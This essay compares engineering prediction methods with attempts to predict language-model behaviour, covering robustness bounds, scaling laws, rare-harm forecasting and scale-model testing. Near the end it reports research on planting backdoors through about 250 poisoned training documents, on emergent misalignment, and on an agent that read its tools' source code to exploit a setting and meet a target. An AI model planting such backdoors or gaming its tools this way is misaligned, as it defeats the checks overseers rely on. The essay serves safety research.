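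Kelly and colleagues used only original tasks that caused at least one error in a panel of five models, and variants that caused at least one in a panel of seven. The failure rates therefore do not apply to everyday requests, which models probably fail less often. Of the 18 models in the final results, 16 came out after the prompts were finished, so the selection did not target them. Misread images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. People working without tools got 90.8 per cent of the original tasks right on a single try, but they did not repeat the tasks or do the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8.

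In about 8 per cent of the wrong tries, the model changed its answer too little. For instance, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the prompt had changed the detail the solution depended on. A single "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, so training a model to ignore all small changes in wording would make some of its answers worse. Engineers don't have this problem with the bar, because a slightly different load should always produce a slightly different sag.

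### Attempts to restore continuity

Some researchers build the missing bound into the network. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues modified attention so that it has a bound when its inputs are limited in size. They also removed layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides a vector by the spread of its entries. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this operation becomes infinitely steep as the spread approaches zero. After each training step, they limited how much any layer's parameters could stretch a vector. From those limits they could calculate a K that holds for the whole network.

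A model of 145 million parameters with a K below 10 correctly predicted 21.2 per cent of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model of that size. Its loss was 5.05 instead of 3.28, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 156 rather than 1 in 27. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the limits until the guaranteed K was 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to help predict the model's behaviour between two tested inputs.

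The bound is also probably far too pessimistic. The largest number inside that network on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the network was nowhere near its worst case. The method works much better for small networks. Two image classifiers were trained to the same 45 per cent accuracy, one with a K of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8, and the one with the smaller K stayed accurate under larger deliberate distortions of the images. A transformer of about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60 per cent accuracy with a K below 2. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model can have a small K and still perform well. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

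Randomised smoothing does not require a K for the network itself. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and takes the most common answer. The larger the majority, the larger the distance within which the answer provably stays the same. The method works on any classifier, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and every answer takes many runs. Either kind of certificate would also have to hold over a large distance to cover a rewording, because replacing one word moves the input from one embedding to another.

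Other engineers have the more modest aim of making the same input always give the same output. Operators run many users' requests through the model together in batches. Adding numbers in a different order can change how the computer rounds them. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in September 2025 that the size of the batch changes the order of addition, and that this was the main reason models gave varying answers even when they always took the most probable token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the finding. Batch-invariant computation keeps this order constant. *CoRun* (2026) defines it as giving a request the same output regardless of its position in the batch or which other requests share the batch.

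The slowdown from this guarantee has shrunk quickly. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a server handling 11 requests lost 56 per cent of its speed if one of them needed a repeatable answer. By June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported that a large Chinese model used batch-invariant computation throughout training and use with minimal overhead. In November, *Detent*, by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), reduced the delay to between 4 and 17 per cent on software where earlier methods had taken 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. The property is easy to lose, however. *God Does Not Play Dice*, by Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), found that 19 of 83 released programs for graphics processors broke it.

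With batch invariance, a developer can replay a failure exactly, and a test result holds for that exact input on the same system, but it may not hold for a different wording. The available remedy is to ask in several wordings and take a majority vote. In Faghih's tests, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0 per cent of a set of school maths problems as originally worded and 89.7 per cent on average over all the wordings. A majority vote over the wordings raised this to 93.6 per cent. Subasic and colleagues found that voting selectively gave their graders 86 per cent of the stability gain from full voting, at about twice the cost of a single judgment instead of five times. Unlike randomised smoothing, a vote over a handful of wordings provides no proof about untried wordings.

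## Gases, training loss and prediction from averages

In Faghih's tests, rewording a question often switched an individual answer between right and wrong, but changed average accuracy much less. Physicists rely on the same difference between individuals and averages to predict how a gas behaves. Nobody can follow the molecules in a bottle of air, each of which collides billions of times a second. But the pressure on the glass combines a huge number of impacts, and physicists can calculate it from the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives such results from the behaviour of a system's parts.

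### Why a gas is predictable

Suppose N molecules move independently around a bottle and each is equally likely to be in the left or the right half. On average, the left half holds N/2 molecules, and the number typically differs from this by √N/2. The relative fluctuation is therefore

(√N/2) / (N/2) = 1/√N

With 100 molecules, the typical fluctuation is 10 per cent. With 10²² molecules, the number in about 0.4 litres of air, it is one part in 10¹¹, which is far too small to notice.

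This result depends on several assumptions:

- There are very many parts, and no single one accounts for much of the total.
- The parts depend on each other only weakly. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error of the average would never fall below a tenth of the variation in a single part, however many parts there were.
- The probabilities stay the same between the calculation and the measurement.
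- The quantity of interest is a total or an average, so it doesn't matter what any one molecule does.

Real fluids sometimes break the second assumption. Near the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, molecules cluster over long distances, and the density varies enough to turn a clear fluid cloudy.

### A formula for the loss

A language model's loss is also an average, taken over all the tokens in a test. With millions of tokens, chance has little effect on it, so two measurements of the same model should nearly agree. This doesn't explain how the loss changes when developers build a larger model. To predict that, they use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of earlier training runs:

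L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other four coefficients determine how quickly the loss approaches it.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 to more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of a published plot and fitted it again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, these values give

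L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, as in Hoffmann's model Chinchilla, the loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 7.

Hoffmann's original coefficients give a similar value for the larger model, 1.92. But the error matters much more when developers use the formula to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The original coefficients imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Publishing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 made it worse, raising the data term by about 13 per cent at typical sizes.

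Some other errors have little effect on the formula. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original fit were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but that this hardly affected the results. If every count is too high by the same percentage, a change in A compensates for the error. Adding a fixed number to every count does more harm, because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage than those of large ones, which distorts the exponent.

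Unlike the gas law, the scaling law has no accepted derivation, so developers can't calculate where it will stop working. For example, it poorly describes five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit.

### Smooth averages and skills that arrive in steps

A model's loss could fall smoothly because the model gets slightly better at everything, or because it acquires many separate skills at different times. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed the second explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first.

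If the k-th quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then a network that has learned the first n quanta still loses an amount proportional to the combined frequency of all the rest:

1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α n^α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the avoidable loss falls as 1/N^α. This has the same form as the parameter term in the scaling law, even though the network learns each quantum all at once.

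Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular binary digits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language was weaker. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by the parameters that mattered most for predicting them, and treated each group as a possible quantum. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory predicted −1.08. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything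 a model learns is discrete.

Later work supports part of this picture. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), a network learned 64 artificial tasks in separate steps, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task. The order in which it learned them depended on more than frequency, because a skill could also become easier once the network had learned another that it built on. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) found that the average also concealed sudden improvements on ordinary English text.

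Some evidence also goes against the idea that networks learn a simple list of separate skills. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that build up internal features gradually before they suddenly master a task, so learning may be more gradual than the jump in score suggests. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quanta that researchers discover often match no recognisable skill. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model predicts the effect of parameters accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

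Two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to predict accuracy on 66 tasks later in a training run. A standard formula based on average loss was off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though it used the true future loss. A small network that used 256,000 individual token probabilities and the early accuracy scores was off by 1.99 points. It also beat a version that received only the average probabilities, which suggests that averaging had discarded useful information.

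### What theories of neural networks have predicted

Some researchers want to derive the behaviour of networks from the training rule, as physicists derived the gas law from mechanics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics. They point out that researchers can record every parameter at every step of training, which physicists can't do with the molecules of a gas.

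One approach imagines a network whose layers are infinitely wide. A layer contains many simple units called neurons, and its width is the number of them. As the width grows, theorists can often stop tracking individual neurons and describe the whole population by a probability distribution, an approach known as mean-field theory. The result depends on how they scale down the network's output:

- If they divide it by the square root of the width, each parameter barely moves during training. The network then behaves like a linear regression, and theorists can calculate its final function and its expected error on new data. But its internal features don't adapt to the data, so the calculation often overestimates how much data a real network needs.
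- If they divide it by the width itself, the features do adapt. From this limit, theorists worked out how to scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as a network gets wider. Developers can therefore tune the rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. The theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

The curvature of the loss is how sharply it rises as the parameters move away from a minimum. Near a minimum with curvature s, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used the whole dataset at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would settle near 200. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising, but not yet why it rises in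 realistic networks. They also have not fully extended the explanation to the training methods that developers use for language models.

Training has conservation laws. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the training steps are infinitely small, a and b change at rates −gb and −ga, where g depends on the current error. The rate of change of a² − b² is then −2gab + 2gab = 0, so a² − b² stays constant. Simon and colleagues describe similar laws for larger networks, and ordinary training breaks these laws slightly and predictably. However, the laws don't limit harm as conservation of energy does. If a² − b² stays at 8, the product ab can still take any value, so the law doesn't limit what the network can output.

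Theorists have had less success with the scaling law. Simon and colleagues know of no framework that reliably predicts its exponents from the data and the design of the network. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), Shu, Jia and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating a large model as an approximation to an infinitely large one and proving upper limits on how far its performance falls short. The exponents in those limits depend partly on the Lipschitz constants of the network's blocks. These limits show how slow improvement could be under the theory's conditions, but actual improvement may be faster.

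### Why one rare output can matter

An unusually fast molecule does not damage a bottle, because the pressure depends on all the molecules together. But a single output from a language model can do harm, for instance by giving someone working instructions for a weapon. If a change in training raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, 3,000 times smaller than the standard error of E in Besiroglu's fit. Yet at a billion requests a day, a failure that affects one request in ten million would happen about 100 times a day.

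A tester who only counts failures needs about n trials to see a failure that occurs once in n trials, a difficulty Littlewood and Strigini found with critical software. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to avoid this by measuring how close each request comes to causing a failure. A model may refuse a request every time a tester tries it and still have a small probability of complying. The researchers could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

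They then used extreme-value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods larger than any on record. For each request with probability p of causing the behaviour, they calculated a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assumed that, among the highest scores, the score exceeded by one request in n follows a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended the line to larger n. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Each tenfold increase in requests halves −ln p. The riskiest request in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 8 per cent, so wider use would carry a serious danger that the small test did not show.

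Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They tested two Claude models and the versions of those models before fine-tuning. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

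The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts missed by less than a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses concerned tiny probabilities. The method worked better on multiple-choice questions that included a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The researchers gave a Claude model many sets of instructions and forecast the highest probability of that answer under any set. These forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.15 on average. However, answers to such questions may not match what a model does as an agent.

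Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, so they missed harmful answers that were worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to more requests of the same kind. In real use, people change their requests after seeing what works, which breaks the assumption that the probabilities stay the same. A flood forecast has a similar weakness if the climate changes, although the climate doesn't change in response to which floods get past the defences.

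OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts resembling real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that these estimates are imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. The paper presents a method that generates prompts from a random variable with a known distribution, so that standard techniques for estimating rare events can work on text.

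### Whether a predictive theory is possible at all

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that nobody will ever have a usable theory of a large network. He compares a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that those 120 entries are right. An engineer would trust an ordinary calculator because a short theory explains how it multiplies, and the tests help to confirm that theory. For a large network, in Worden's view, the only theory is a list of billions of parameters, and the only way to use it is to run the network. He concludes that testers can never confidently extrapolate from their tests.

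A system can be too complicated to describe in full and still have some properties that a short theory predicts. A complete description of a bottle of gas would be far longer than any network's list of parameters, yet a short formula predicts the gas's pressure. The scaling law likewise predicts the loss of hundreds of different networks with five coefficients.

A tester can also learn more from Worden's table than Worden allows. Suppose the tester picks the 120 multiplications at random from those that users will request. If the table were wrong on 2.5 per cent of requests, it would pass all the tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it does pass them all, the tester can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2.5 per cent, without any theory of the table. One of Worden's examples of acceptable use, a self-driving taxi with better expected safety than human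 drivers, seems to need this kind of statistical evidence. But the inference covers only the average over similar requests. It doesn't identify which entries are wrong or rule out errors much rarer than one in 120, and it fails if users start asking for different multiplications.

His objection is more convincing against claims that a model will never do a particular thing. No scaling law or infinite-width theory supports such a claim about a language model. Worden proposes instead to enclose the network in a guardrail, an outer system that has a tractable theory and can block harmful outputs. He accepts that the guardrail would need to predict effects on people and society as well as on physical objects. This makes his proposal hard to carry out, because a short, reliable theory of human society may be no easier to find than one of a neural network.

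Nguyen (2026) takes a more moderate position in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that code and mathematics specify a network completely, so researchers could in principle analyze it exactly, but that it is usually too complex for them to do so. He credits infinite-width theories and scaling laws with predictive power beyond the conditions researchers have tested. He also notes that researchers still can't predict, among other things, when a network will remain reliable on unfamiliar inputs or when small changes to an input will cause it to make errors.

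The evidence largely supports Nguyen, although the scaling law's success is easy to overstate. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models. The six smallest followed a power law, but the largest did not, and the researchers left it out when they measured the exponent. Without a derivation of the law, developers can't say in advance whether the next model will follow the curve. Nguyen points out that gravity is different, because the same law describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit.

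Simon and colleagues reply to sceptics that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that partial theories are already useful for training large models. They hope that learning mechanics will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. But they say the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, and they place a model's goals and personality at the level furthest from the theory. Even if their programme succeeds, safety engineers would still need a way to predict rare harmful outputs from average behaviour.

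## Ship models, and whether small AI models predict large ones

A developer can usually afford to train a very large language model only once, so it bases many design decisions on experiments with smaller ones. Nineteenth-century shipbuilders had the same problem, because a full-size hull was too expensive to build as an experiment. The English engineer William Froude solved it by towing model hulls 3, 6 and 12 feet long and measuring the force on each. In 1871 the Admiralty towed a warship, HMS Greyhound, to check his method at full size. It also paid for a test tank at his home in Torquay.

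The hard part was converting measurements from the model into predictions for the ship. A ship 25 times as long as its model does not need 25 times the force, and it isn't obvious how fast the model should go. Similitude is the set of conditions under which an engineer can predict a full-size system's behaviour from a scale model's.

### Numbers without units

A hull's resistance can't depend on whether someone measures the hull in feet or metres. Physicists can therefore write any physical law as a relation between dimensionless numbers, in which the units cancel. *Similarity Learning with neural networks* (2024) states this result, Buckingham's theorem, and notes that Galileo, Newton, Fourier and Maxwell used the idea long before anyone proved it. In its usual form, the theorem reduces n quantities measured in k independent units to n − k dimensionless numbers.

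The force R on a towed hull depends on its speed v and length L, on gravity g, and on the water's density ρ and kinematic viscosity ν (how strongly the water resists flowing, relative to its density). These six quantities involve three units, the kilogram, the metre and the second, which leaves three numbers:

R/(ρv²L²), v/√(gL) and vL/ν

The Froude number, v/√(gL), governs the waves the hull makes. The Reynolds number, vL/ν, governs friction. If the model has the same shape as the ship and both numbers match, then R/(ρv²L²) must match too, so the engineer can calculate the ship's resistance, R, from the model's.

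According to *AI Buckingham* (2026), the theorem has two limitations. Many other sets of dimensionless numbers would satisfy it equally well, and it does not rank them by relevance. It also can't reveal a missing quantity. If an engineer left out gravity, for example, the analysis would look complete but lack the Froude number.

A 1:25 model of a 100-metre ship is 4 metres long. If the ship moves at 10 metres per second, its Froude number is 10/√(9.81 × 100), or 0.32, and the model has the same Froude number at 2 metres per second. At these speeds in the same water, the ship's Reynolds number is a billion and the model's is 8 million, which is 125 times too small. To match the ship's Reynolds number, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second, about as fast as an airliner.

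Froude therefore matched the waves and calculated the friction separately, using measurements he had made by towing flat boards. Suppose the model needs a force of 30 newtons and has 3.2 square metres of hull under water. A formula that tank operators adopted in 1957 gives a friction coefficient of

0.075 / (log₁₀(Reynolds number) − 2)²

This comes to 0.0031 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship. Friction on the model is ½ × 1,000 × 2² × 3.2 × 0.0031, or about 20 newtons. The other 10 newtons come mainly from waves. At equal Froude numbers the wave force grows with v²L², so for the ship it is 25 × 625 = 15,625 times larger, or about 156,000 newtons. Friction on the ship adds about 153,000, for a total of 309,000. Multiplying all 30 newtons by 15,625 would give 469,000, about 50 per cent too much.

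The tank test is wrong about friction, but the engineer knows that it is wrong, and by how much.

### What might replace the Froude number

AI researchers can't use units, as physicists do, to narrow down which combinations of variables might matter. Parameters and tokens are plain counts, so every ratio or product of them is dimensionless, and Buckingham's theorem rules none of them out. Researchers have to find the useful combinations by experiment.

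In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the contents of small images. They plotted each model's avoidable loss against the fraction of training completed, with both scaled to equal 1 at the end of the run. The curves for all the sizes fell on top of each other. When the learning rate declined to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less late in training than those from repeated runs of a single size. Physicists see the same kind of collapse when they rescale measurements from systems of different sizes.

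The loss formula explains part of this. If a developer divides the computing budget between N parameters and D tokens in the best way, then αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. After a fraction x of the training, the avoidable loss divided by its final value is

(1 + r/x^β) / (1 + r), where r = α/β

Because N cancels out, the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted imply that a model of any size has about 14 per cent more avoidable loss halfway through training than at the end. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate. Qiu and colleagues needed a separate model of the randomness in training to explain the other cases.

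Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same collapse in realistic language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. It appeared when three things matched across sizes:

- The number of training tokens per parameter, D/N.
- The schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls.
- A timescale τ = b/(ηλD), where b is the number of tokens in each training step, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. It is roughly the fraction of the run over which the training program averages its updates.

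Meta's Llama-2 models differed in tokens per parameter and in τ, and their curves did not coincide. Bergsma and colleagues also used the common curve to find faults. In one training run of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical error showed up as a departure from the curve well before the loss itself began to rise.

Tokens per parameter and τ therefore play part of the Froude number's role, but only for the loss. A small run that matches a large one on both has a loss curve of the same shape.

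### Reusing a learning rate

Developers also want to know which settings to use for the large model, above all the learning rate. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for reusing a narrow network's learning rate on a wide one. Theorists derived the rules from infinitely wide networks.

A neuron in a network of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. Before training, the parameters are random and their contributions partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n. The changes made by training all push the sum in the same direction, which depends on the inputs, so their effects add up in proportion to n. If a network grows from width 256 to 8,192, each parameter should therefore move 1/32 as far per step to have the same effect on the sum. In Adam, a common training method, the learning rate roughly sets how far each parameter moves, so μP divides the learning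 rate in these layers by the width. It leaves the rate unchanged in the embedding layer, which looks up one token at a time and does not sum across the width.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best learning rate for an ordinary image network shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, but stayed the same under μP. The researchers then tuned a language model of 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the training. Weight decay and other settings that limit overfitting did not carry over in the same way.

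Researchers have since tested the method on transformers of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). That paper extends the method to networks that combine transformer layers with another design. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves the effect, but only for linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

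The original explanation for μP has held up less well than the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the updates line up with the inputs in Llama-style models. The assumption behind μP held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the updates no longer had a larger effect in wide networks, so μP's smaller steps made those networks learn too slowly. Learning rates still transferred with a form of weight decay that doesn't depend on the learning rate. When the width doubles and the learning rate halves, this weight decay lets the parameters settle at about half the size, so each step changes them by the same proportion as before. In effect, this cancels μP's correction for most of the run.

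In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) proposed a different explanation. They identified four differences between μP and the ordinary set-up and tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate alone gave nearly all of μP's benefit.

Developers can use μP without knowing why it works, and they have trained several open language models with versions of it. But Froude could tell when his conversion would need correcting because he had separated the effects of waves from those of friction. Because μP has two competing explanations, developers have less basis for predicting which design changes will break it.

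### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of a large model from small ones are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve

L = aC^b + c

to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, where C is the amount of computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training started, and without using any partial results, the company predicted its final loss on a collection of internal program code that was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate.

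OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate. Because this requires estimating how often the small models succeed, OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

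The method could thus cover only skills that the small models already had to some degree, not emergent abilities, which small models lack altogether. A trend also reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and it published no comparable forecast of GPT-4's exam results or of how often the model would comply with harmful requests.

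### From loss to abilities

HumanEval may have been a favourable case. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, July 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On each of the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

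The details of a test could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie, Hu and Cho caution that their data came from only two projects, and that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

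Fitted curves are even less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of model. Hu and colleagues took curves fitted to one family of models and applied them to others with different data, sizes and designs. The errors were about four times as large as for new runs of the original family.

One response is to predict what scores are attainable instead of how a particular model will perform. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of thousands of fine-tuned models and estimated the score that 98 per cent of them fell below at each level of training computation. On four of six benchmarks, between 96 and 100 per cent of later models also fell below these limits. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding them. The researchers tested the limits only at levels of computation that the earlier models had already reached,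 so their result supports predictions about later models but not about larger ones.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about small models, provided that researchers tune them thoroughly. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. But one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

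To predict abilities from loss, Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a finding from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). Among models trained on the same data, those with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, and size, architecture and training settings make little difference. Lourie, Cho and colleagues mostly assume this, but they checked it on a few tasks, including easy science questions, and found the same relationship between loss and ability in two transformer designs. Changing the training data breaks the relationship. It is also only approximate, as Hu and colleagues showed with their forecasts from individual tokens.

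This finding is compatible with the 39 per cent figure. Two models with the same loss can get the same score on a task even if nobody could have predicted that score from models with higher losses.

Loss would then be the quantity to match, as the Froude number is for waves. An engineer can always tow a ship model at the speed that gives the right Froude number, but a small network may be unable to reach a large one's loss. According to the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with a billion parameters and unlimited data would still have a loss of about 2.17, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Matching Chinchilla would take at least 11 billion parameters. A developer can therefore use equal loss to compare existing models or to choose the cheaper of two designs, but cannot use it to observe in a small model what a much better one will do.

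Extending the curve doesn't solve this problem. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws agreed near the data points and diverged further from them, because small errors in the fit greatly changed the estimated minimum loss.

### Poisoned training data

For at least one safety problem, researchers have found a quantity that holds across model sizes. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, by publishing web pages that end up in a model's training data. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

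In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The successfully poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

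Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

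I think this is the closest thing to similitude in AI safety so far, because a test on a small model gives the right answer for one 20 times larger. The result covers only simple backdoors, though, and more complicated behaviours might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them.

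### What a tank test for safety would need

Froude's models had the same shape as the ships. The equivalent for networks is to keep the data, design and fine-tuning the same and change only the size and the settings that depend on it. A developer can do this within one family of models, but published comparisons often mix families, and their results conflict. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this effect grew with size across 13 models, with a correlation of 0.67. The effect was near zero in the smallest models and largest in one with 671 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between the effect and model size in eight open models.

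Both results could be right, because the correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and at least five of the eight open models had 31 billion or fewer. If both are, a developer who tested only small models would have seen little sign of the problem.

A tank test also needs a number that, if it is the same for the model and the ship, makes them behave alike. AI models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, and the document count serves the same purpose for simple backdoors. Nobody has found such a number for most unwanted behaviour, and a larger model may behave better or worse than a smaller one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In some cases the larger model broke a rule that the smaller one had kept, because it read the source code of its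 tools and found a setting to exploit. In others, only the larger model recognised the ethical problem and refused.

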